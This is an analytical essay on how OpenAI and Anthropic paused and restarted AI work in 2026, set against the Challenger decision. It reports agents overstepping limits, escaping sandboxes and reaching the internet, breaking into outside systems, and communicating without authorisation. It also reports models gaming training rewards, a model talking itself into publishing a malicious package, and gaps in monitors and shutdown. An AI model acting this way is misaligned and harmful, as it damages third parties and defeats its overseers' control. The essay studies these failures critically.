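Mulloy's remark about 24 previous flights shows how a good record can mislead. If each launch had a one in twenty chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 29 per cent of the time (0.95^24 ≈ 0.29). The successes were therefore weak evidence of safety, and weaker still for a launch on a far colder morning than any of the previous ones. They probably felt like strong evidence to people who had been present for all 24.

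The commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to act or to tell their superiors. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the disaster.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. After years of studying the documents and witnesses' accounts, she concluded that they had mostly followed NASA's rules, including those for granting exceptions, and had sincerely believed that the joints were an acceptable risk. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers repeatedly found signs of danger. Each time, the project formally acknowledged the higher risk, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the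 risk, and the shuttle flew. Similar damage was then less alarming the next time, because they had already accepted something like it.

Much of the commission's evidence fits her account. Arnold Aldrich, a senior shuttle manager, went back through the readiness reviews held before each flight. An early one gave figures for the O-ring erosion and recorded limited concern. A review in early 1985 just referred back to those figures, and later ones noted only that erosion had occurred again and was not a concern. Even Boisjoly's main chart that night came unchanged from an earlier presentation on why it was acceptable to keep flying. He had been comfortable with some erosion at ordinary temperatures, and objected only when the forecast was well outside that experience.

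The closest parallel to a restart decision began in July 1985, the summer before the accident. Engineers had found that the main seal in one joint failed on a recent flight, so NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which formally barred it from flying until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy could both impose and waive the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor his superior knew. Each waiver allowed work to continue after a warning, and after several flights without a disaster, the next waiver must have seemed routine.

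Vaughan explains those waivers better than a theory of deliberate rule-breaking does. Her account explains less of what happened on the final evening, when, as Lund and Boisjoly both testified, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe instead of showing, as usual, that it was safe. But it helps explain that reversal, because after years in which everyone had accepted some erosion, the engineers' objection looked like the departure from normal practice, and Marshall wanted them to justify it.

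The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from financial failure by asking for efficiency, and staff move away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both movements tend to carry the work towards the accident boundary.

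People can see the first two boundaries because accounts show losses and staff feel tired. They often discover the third only by crossing it. Backup safeguards make it harder to see, since removing one usually has no immediate effect while the others still work. Several teams may each drop a precaution that seems redundant without knowing what the others have dropped. Rasmussen argued that the last mistake before an accident is often just the trigger, and that without it something else would probably have set the accident off. He recommended making the boundary visible and giving people practice in working near it, which he thought would achieve more than campaigns against individual errors.

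At an AI lab, drift might mean that one team gives agents a little more network access to finish a test, another switches off a noisy alert, and a third assumes that the sandbox will hold anyway. Reuters' sources described similar unchecked changes to OpenAI's internal tools. None of these teams has to be under orders or even feel hurried. Drift can therefore fit almost any accident after the event, which is its weakness as an explanation. To show that it caused a particular accident, investigators would need a record of which precautions people dropped, when and why, and OpenAI's published accounts do not go back far enough to provide one.

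Familiarity can shorten the stop after an incident. The first time agents escape, a lab may halt everything. If it repairs the hole and nothing bad follows, the fifth escape may lead to only an afternoon's work and a note in the log. This could be reasonable if the staff have come to understand the problem. It could also be a repeat of the O-ring pattern, and people who are used to the warnings will find it hard to tell which.

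### The price of objecting

Just before the teleconference ended, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had already given his view, that managers had a right to decide, and that he saw no point in going further. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard the next morning that an issue had come up and that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers were opposed. Managers had overruled Boisjoly and Thompson without anyone threatening them, and this was enough to make their opposition look like consent. People are likely to fall silent sooner if they also fear for their jobs.

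In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff called in three safety researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal. About a week later the company called Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

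The company suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour, as OpenAI did when it investigated the attack. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni had been working on a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide the reasoning altogether, and had discussed it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. He denies giving confidential information to The Information.

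OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI has not published the details. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link this to the Hugging Face incident or to contact with METR.

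The researchers deny leaking anything and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had the access for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and says she reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake.

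Outsiders cannot settle this. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited the pair's use of disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. Korbak called this good security practice. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal and that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. A security team looking for a leak would reasonably worry about messages it could not recover, whatever they contained. But OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, and it has not said publicly what she did wrong.

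Unclear rules may be part of the explanation. In their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies on outside investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry. They asked the company to state plainly how employees may work with outside safety groups, keep its promise to embed outside assessors and preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI says its policies were already clear. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Journal's reporting that a leader at the company told staff it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

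Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute. Former OpenAI employees have also predicted a chilling effect, and thezvi noted that current staff had not commented. Their silence could come from fear or from a wish to stay out of a personnel matter.

Some chilling effect is likely even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Employees know that three outspoken colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs on the same day, but they cannot see the evidence from the confidential investigation. Some will also remember that in April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation was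 a pretext and that he was punished for taking security concerns to the board. An engineer who doubts a repair will weigh such cases even if the law protects whistleblowers, because a lawsuit takes years and the restart may be tomorrow.

Unlike the warnings about monitoring, these dismissals came after a major incident, and the two people dismissed had helped investigate it. Neither side has linked the dismissals to a decision to resume work, so they are evidence about the conditions in which staff would object to a restart, but do not show that anyone forced a restart.

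Staff can also give up on objecting and leave. David Robinson resigned soon after the dismissals. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. His essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, criticised the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, according to The Indian Express. He traced this approach to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and to develop a better science of how models behave when unobserved before building much more capable ones.

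Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of approach, but said the pace of work had made that next to impossible (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). A fast pace makes it harder to object even when no manager is hostile, because someone who has a safety report to finish for the next launch has little time to argue that launches come too often.

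After 12 launches, Robinson was well placed to judge the company's pace, but his criticism is general and does not establish that haste decided any particular restart. There is also a case for releasing a model and learning from its use. OpenAI discovered how sycophantic its GPT-4o update was only after people began using it, and reversed it within days. This approach suits mistakes that a lab can quickly notice and undo, unlike the attack on Hugging Face.

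OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company paused training in August and September 2026, both times after its agents had acted outside their permitted limits, which is the reactive pattern Robinson described. But it could also cite a case in which staff objections had worked. On 28 September, within days of dismissing the three researchers, it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised, The New York Times reported.

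## OpenAI's stops and restarts in 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back at least ten things in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Astra. Some were single training runs and others were whole programmes. The table lists them in rough order, along with the warning signs in May, when the company stopped nothing. Several of the stops overlapped, so adding up their lengths would count some days twice.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | For how long | Evidence for restarting | Who decided, and the board's part |
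|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Nothing, although staff saw agents break their limits in training | – | – | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what staff had seen |
| Before late July | A pre-release model in internal use | Until new controls were ready | A replay of earlier misbehaviour under the new controls | Nobody named |
| 5 to 7 July | Cyber tests | About two days | A rebuilt package service | Nobody named; unclear whether any director knew |
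| From about 20 July | Research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet | Days for some jobs, over five weeks for others | A check of each job against new security controls | Nobody named; the board's safety committee received briefings |
| Probably by 4 August | RL training on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger systems, attack tests and wider monitoring | Nobody named |
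| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Much of it still stopped on 18 August | A move to systems that met the new standard | Nobody named |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | At least ten days | Smaller runs and tests, which OpenAI had said it wanted first | Nobody named |
| 7 August to 3 September | Astra's release | Up to 27 days | Limits on access and on the model's cyber abilities | Nobody named; leadership decides under OpenAI's framework |
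| 20 September | The training run whose agent escaped | For good | None, because OpenAI abandoned the run | Nobody named |
| About 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | About six days, until 1 October | Repairs, and attempts by AI agents to break out | Nobody named |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release | OpenAI shelved it | – | Nobody named; OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns |

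### A model that came back

By the time OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, it had already paused and restored the pre-release model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. According to OpenAI, the model was unusually persistent, for example in an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model.

OpenAI checked its new controls by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The controls caught far more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI considered what they missed low severity, IT Brief reported. In one example, the model noticed that something it needed was missing and tried to get into other running machines. From the article, OpenAI seems to have counted this case as low severity. If so, the rating looks lenient given what its agents did in July.

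A replay is good evidence that controls catch behaviour the company already knows about, but much weaker evidence that they catch behaviour nobody has seen yet, which a persistent model is likely to produce.

OpenAI also had its monitoring tools interrupt suspicious sessions. The user could then review the case and decide whether the session should continue. Each interruption therefore left a small restart decision to someone who usually wanted the task finished and so had a reason to approve it. A colleague with no stake in the task would judge more impartially, though the work would take longer.

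### The signs in May

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on OpenAI's package service asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. An internal team noticed behaviour of this kind in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

In its plainer account of the incident, OpenAI writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI wrote "could" instead in the technical report. "Should" implies that someone made a mistake, which "could" leaves open. A company that expects lawsuits has reason to prefer "could", but "should" matches OpenAI's other admissions, including that there were weaknesses in how it passed warnings on.

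The missed signs mattered for training as well as network security. The agents were in reinforcement learning runs for several research models, one of which later led the attack. OpenAI found afterwards that, during a run that contributed to this model, agents had increasingly communicated without authorisation, tried to find hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour. If staff had paused in May, they might have corrected the rewards while the model was still learning. By the time they were testing the model in July, it had already learned the behaviour.

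OpenAI did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning during the July cyber tests. It later estimated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This makes the 7 July restart harder to defend. OpenAI had lowered other safeguards because they would have hidden the models' full ability, but a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning does not make the model weaker. The company could probably have restarted the tests the same day with the monitors running and still got its results.

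### Jobs that returned one at a time

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some jobs then restarted under the new controls, while others needed more changes.

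The new requirements included stronger sandboxes for any model-written code. OpenAI also rearranged its networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough for agents to reach the internet or other internal networks. In July, agents had gained such access through the package service.

This was a better way to restart than the one OpenAI used on 7 July, because a job stayed off until where and how it ran met the standard, however long that took. But OpenAI did not explain who decided whether a job met the standard. If the team that wanted its job back decided, the arrangement would protect much less than it appears to.

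The halt covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune reported that the company kept working on its customer products and other research. On 19 August, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and that OpenAI was pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

### Astra and the August pauses

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, describes two ways a model can reach that level. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

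OpenAI paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and let the rest continue. The company told the White House in advance that it planned to delay the release, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios reported that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was acting on a test result before the model had caused any known harm.

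On 18 August OpenAI announced the two-week pause in RL training on models it intended to release. It wrote about the pause in the past tense, which suggests that training had already resumed. If so, the pause began by 4 August at the latest, and OpenAI left it out of its 7 August announcement about Astra. Outsiders would then have learned of the pause only after it ended, too late to ask beforehand what the company needed to see to resume training.

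OpenAI said its staff had used the time to strengthen the research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses and extend the monitoring. It did not publish the results of those attacks in the announcement, so outsiders could not tell whether two weeks had been enough or was simply the longest the company was willing to wait.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold. It wanted to use smaller runs to see how models behaved, confirm that its safeguards worked and gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It repeated this plan on 26 August and restarted the run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The 26 August text may have gone through days of review while the results came in, so the quick change is not suspicious by itself. But "more evidence" is a weak criterion for restarting, because almost any new result satisfies it and nobody outside the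 company can check whether OpenAI applied it strictly.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Astra's release was also still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI formally placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September, and on 3 September began releasing it to a limited set of organisations as GPT-6 Astra. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber abilities. It is hard to say how much the August work delayed the launch, because the release date was unclear even before OpenAI announced the slowdown.

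### The escape of 20 September

Seventeen days after the rollout began, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. It was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested the network, found a gap in the filtering and asked an outside chatbot for help with its task and for other ways to reach the web, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). The known consequences were minor.

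OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong. The monitoring did raise an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

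In August, OpenAI told its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The September run continued for five times that long. The alert may have had a lower priority. If so, nobody broke the rule, but OpenAI's system did not treat an agent reaching the internet as a top priority.

The company decided not to resume training that model, even though earlier training had penalised this behaviour. That was probably wise, because closing the gap would not have changed the model's behaviour.

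### When the wider pause began

Reports give three different dates for the start of these events. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the escape to 2 September. The Tribune reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which would mean the pause began on 20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that OpenAI decided to halt within hours of a disclosure on Friday 25 September.

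The 2 September date is almost certainly a mistake for 20 September. Rediff and Business Standard both took 20 September from OpenAI's report, and counting back 11 days from 1 October gives the same date.

The other two dates are consistent because OpenAI stopped work in two steps. It stopped the affected run on 20 September and, according to its report, "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The 11 days therefore count from 20 September. The wider pause most likely began on 25 September and lasted about six days, though it could have begun slightly earlier if OpenAI stopped the other runs before announcing the pause.

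OpenAI may have kept training other highly capable models for up to five days after the escape, on systems that could have had the same gap. It may have closed the gap in those systems straight away, which would make the delay much less worrying.

Condon also linked the pause to incidents OpenAI disclosed on 25 September, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI's report gives the 20 September escape as the reason for the pause. But the company announced the pause on the same day it disclosed the other incidents, when lawmakers were already pressing labs to slow down, and the publicity may have made a wider halt easier to agree on.

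### The evidence for restarting on 1 October

OpenAI had set two conditions for ending the wider pause: confirming that it had closed the gap and running more attack tests on its systems. It added blocking controls at two points, either of which would have stopped the September agent, and barred internet access during training of its most advanced models.

In the attack tests, OpenAI's own agents broke out of its sandboxes, moved between systems and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart. The Straits Times reported that one of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into a lot of web software. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

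This is far stronger evidence than OpenAI had on 7 July, when it had seen at most a few failed attempts to reach outside addresses. But the condition required only that OpenAI run the tests. It didn't specify any result that would prevent training from resuming, so OpenAI could meet it even though the agents had found several ways out.

OpenAI's assurance that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet unseen means there could still be difficult routes that are hidden, or easy ones that monitoring would detect. The July agents worked for days on difficult routes, and in September staff took hours to act on an alert they had noticed. A test in which the same agents tried again after the repairs and failed would be more reassuring.

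A lab can estimate how many flaws its testers have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose team A finds ten flaws and team B finds eight, with four in common. Team B found 40 per cent of team A's flaws, so its eight are probably about 40 per cent of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams found 14, leaving about six. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Teams made up of copies of the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

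OpenAI announced the restart of training on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. It had a good reason to delay some details, because publishing a flaw in Brotli before the tool's maintainers had released a fix would have helped attackers. But it could have announced the restart earlier without describing the flaw.

### What METR and Redwood reviewed

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a project separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each group sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

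The reviewers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, not the version OpenAI was using on 1 October. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked. Their findings therefore apply more directly to the research jobs that returned in late July and early August than to the October restart.

The weaknesses are still relevant to October, because a lab that extends a monitoring system to more of its work also extends any weakness it has not fixed. OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the two groups had not verified this when they published, and the claim covered only OpenAI's "production safeguards". That phrase could exclude some research systems, where most of the training and testing in question takes place.

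OpenAI probably knew of at least some of the weaknesses well before October, since it said the findings had helped it strengthen safeguards as it expanded the system. It received a 61-page report, but the groups agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Two researchers could not have certified a whole lab in three weeks. Even a short return visit before 1 October to check the repairs would have given outsiders evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements.

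### Who made these decisions

OpenAI uses "we" when it announces a pause or a restart. In its August announcements, it names no executive who approved either and describes no vote or recommendation by the board. It does identify the safety, security and research teams that receive urgent alerts and can stop work quickly, but it has published less about who can restart work.

Altman or a designee presumably approved Astra's rollout, since the Preparedness Framework gives them authority over releases. Altman also commented publicly on the September pause, promising to keep reviewing agents' internet access during training, but this doesn't show that he made the decision to pause, since a chief executive would comment on it either way.

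The board's Safety and Security Committee had the power to halt Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra. Its members may have asked hard questions about both models, as Zico Kolter said they had about earlier ones, but no known published evidence shows that they blocked a restart, asked for one or learned of the October restart beforehand.

### Haste or caution

One reading of this record is that OpenAI was in a hurry and paused for little longer than it took to reassure the public. It restarted cyber tests two days after finding a compromised service. In August it paused RL training for two weeks, restarted its largest run shortly afterwards and began releasing Astra six days after that. Another agent escaped within the month.

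The September escape is weaker support for this reading than it first appears. The agent that escaped was doing a search task in a research run, and nothing published links the gap it used to Astra's launch or to the largest run. The flaws that OpenAI's own agents found in late September are more troubling. Many of them had probably been there on 28 August, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening and attacking the same systems. Either the August tests were too short, which would be evidence of haste, or the testers were not good enough to find what later agents found, which would not.

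After 20 September, OpenAI gave up on the model involved in the escape and stopped work on all its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, even though it was preparing for a stock-market listing and needed new products to sell. Haste does not explain these decisions well. The escape had done little apparent harm, and a company determined to keep going could have closed the gap and continued, much as OpenAI had in early July.

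The opposite reading is that OpenAI put caution first. It accepted delays it described as very costly, used computing power for monitoring and cancelled a release because its researchers were worried. It wrote in September that it had acted on its commitment to slow or stop work it could not make safe.

But this interpretation does not easily explain the 7 July restart, or why an agent kept running for hours after an alert when the company had told staff to act within 30 minutes. The cost of the pauses is also less clear than OpenAI suggests, since it gave no figure in its August accounts and its products stayed on sale throughout.

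The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI acted out of caution, although other motives could have led to the same decision. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Business customers would not want such a model either. OpenAI was also in the middle of its wider pause, and it would have struggled to explain releasing a less controllable model a few weeks later. It had released GPT-6.2 by early December, so the cancellation did not keep it out of the market for long. Even so, many companies would have released the model with a warning and promised to fix it later.

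OpenAI seems to have become more careful between July and October, mostly in response to its own failures. It tested little before restarting in July, tested more in August, and had agents attack its systems in September. The 7 July restart looks hasty whatever the motive, because OpenAI did not yet know why its agents kept breaking their limits. The 1 October decision looks reasonable based on the company's account of the evidence, which nobody outside OpenAI has fully checked.

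The restart of 28 August is the hardest to judge. OpenAI had spent more than a month on repairs, but it was days away from an important launch. It would help to know whether anyone testing the systems that month asked for more time, and what answer they got.

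## Pauses and withdrawals at other labs

Three days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped some of its work that summer and restarted most of it. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to compare with OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's cyber tests

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. The search began on 23 July 2026, and that day staff found signs that Claude, the company's AI model, had reached the internet from tests that should have been closed off. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day, staff had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, and in the most serious case it reached a database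 containing several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helps it run such tests, had misunderstood each other about the setup, so the machines were online although Claude's instructions said they were not. Claude therefore did not have to escape from anything. The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

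Anthropic stopped its tests within a day of finding the evidence, but the earliest incident had happened in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the tests were running again by 31 August. The company had paused its internal tests only briefly. The post states that tests by outside partners had also resumed, although Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had not said when it would lift that pause. The post does not give the date when partner tests resumed, so we know only that the pause lasted at most 39 days.

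Before restarting the internal tests, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest tests to better isolated systems. Outside testers must now check before every test that a supposedly closed environment is closed, and must have the model try to break out under close supervision. They must also confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that cannot complete its task often looks for a way round it. OpenAI's agents had mostly discussed tasks that its models had never solved.

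These are much stronger precautions than OpenAI took before its restart on 7 July. But Anthropic also restarted before it knew why its models had behaved as they did, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* pointed out. On 30 July the company had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it also named two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

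Restarting without a full explanation can be reasonable if the tests are properly sealed off from the outside, because a reckless model can do little damage there. This reasoning does not apply to tests that need the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests, Anthropic said it would work with outside testers to find out whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that exceeded its limits.

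### Training tasks and reassigned engineers

Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, which trains models on scored practice tasks called "environments". For several weeks, it switched off the higher-risk environments for unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Some environments stayed off pending human review, and others pending a better monitor. OpenAI similarly kept many Astra jobs stopped until it had moved them to more secure systems.

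In mid-August, when this pause was probably still under way, Anthropic said publicly that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The company may have meant a general halt to training, but outsiders could easily have concluded that it had paused nothing.

Anthropic had intervened in its training twice before the incidents came to light. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved version. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than its systems could check them. The company's own account describes production pressure, although it does not say that anyone told staff to hurry. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

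Even so, some faulty environments remained in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic does not explain why. The reviewers may have had too many warnings to check, or seen so many false ones that they stopped expecting a real one.

An experiment suggests that these environments matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Simulated attacks are weaker evidence than real ones, and the company does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour. But if it is one cause, a lab that restarts training on faulty tasks may cause another incident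 even if it has repaired its sandboxes well.

In early April, Anthropic decided that its defences were not keeping up with its models and began reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its normal work. Most had done so by early summer, but some coverage also made the reassignment sound like a response to the July findings.

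The company set these restart criteria in advance and apparently kept to them, at some commercial cost. It has not published them, so nobody outside the company can say how demanding they were. The effort also overlooked tests, especially those run with outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

Anthropic says its security team directed the April effort. It does not say who approved the pauses and restarts that summer, or whether its directors took part.

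### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic lost a product already on sale because the US government intervened. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A few trusted partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the US Department of Commerce as the source of the order.

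The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reported Anthropic's objection that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad way past the safeguards. When Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones, all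 of them could write the same demonstration.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19 days of suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It described these promises as a mixture of existing work and its own proposals, so it is unclear which the government required.

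Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to restore its newest model quickly, but it first had to satisfy officials with no stake in its sales. Anthropic therefore had to show that restarting was justified. The same arrangement would have helped at OpenAI in early July.

Having independent officials decide removes one conflict of interest, but it did not necessarily lead to a good decision here. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the suspension protected nobody from this technique, and customers lost a useful product for almost three weeks. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. Still, an order that gives no specific reason leaves a company guessing what it must fix. Officials need good evidence, and they need to tell the company what would allow the product to return.

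### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The promise was never quite unconditional, and a later version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor built equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards.

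In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with narrower ones. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant rivals can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy promises no delay when the race is close and a relevant rival can't make that argument, which is when executives would be under the most pressure to continue.

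Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic called the addition mostly a clarification, and its wording leaves the decision entirely to the company.

Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest requirements would be very hard for a company to meet alone. The policy also relies on the race argument against pausing alone. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition".

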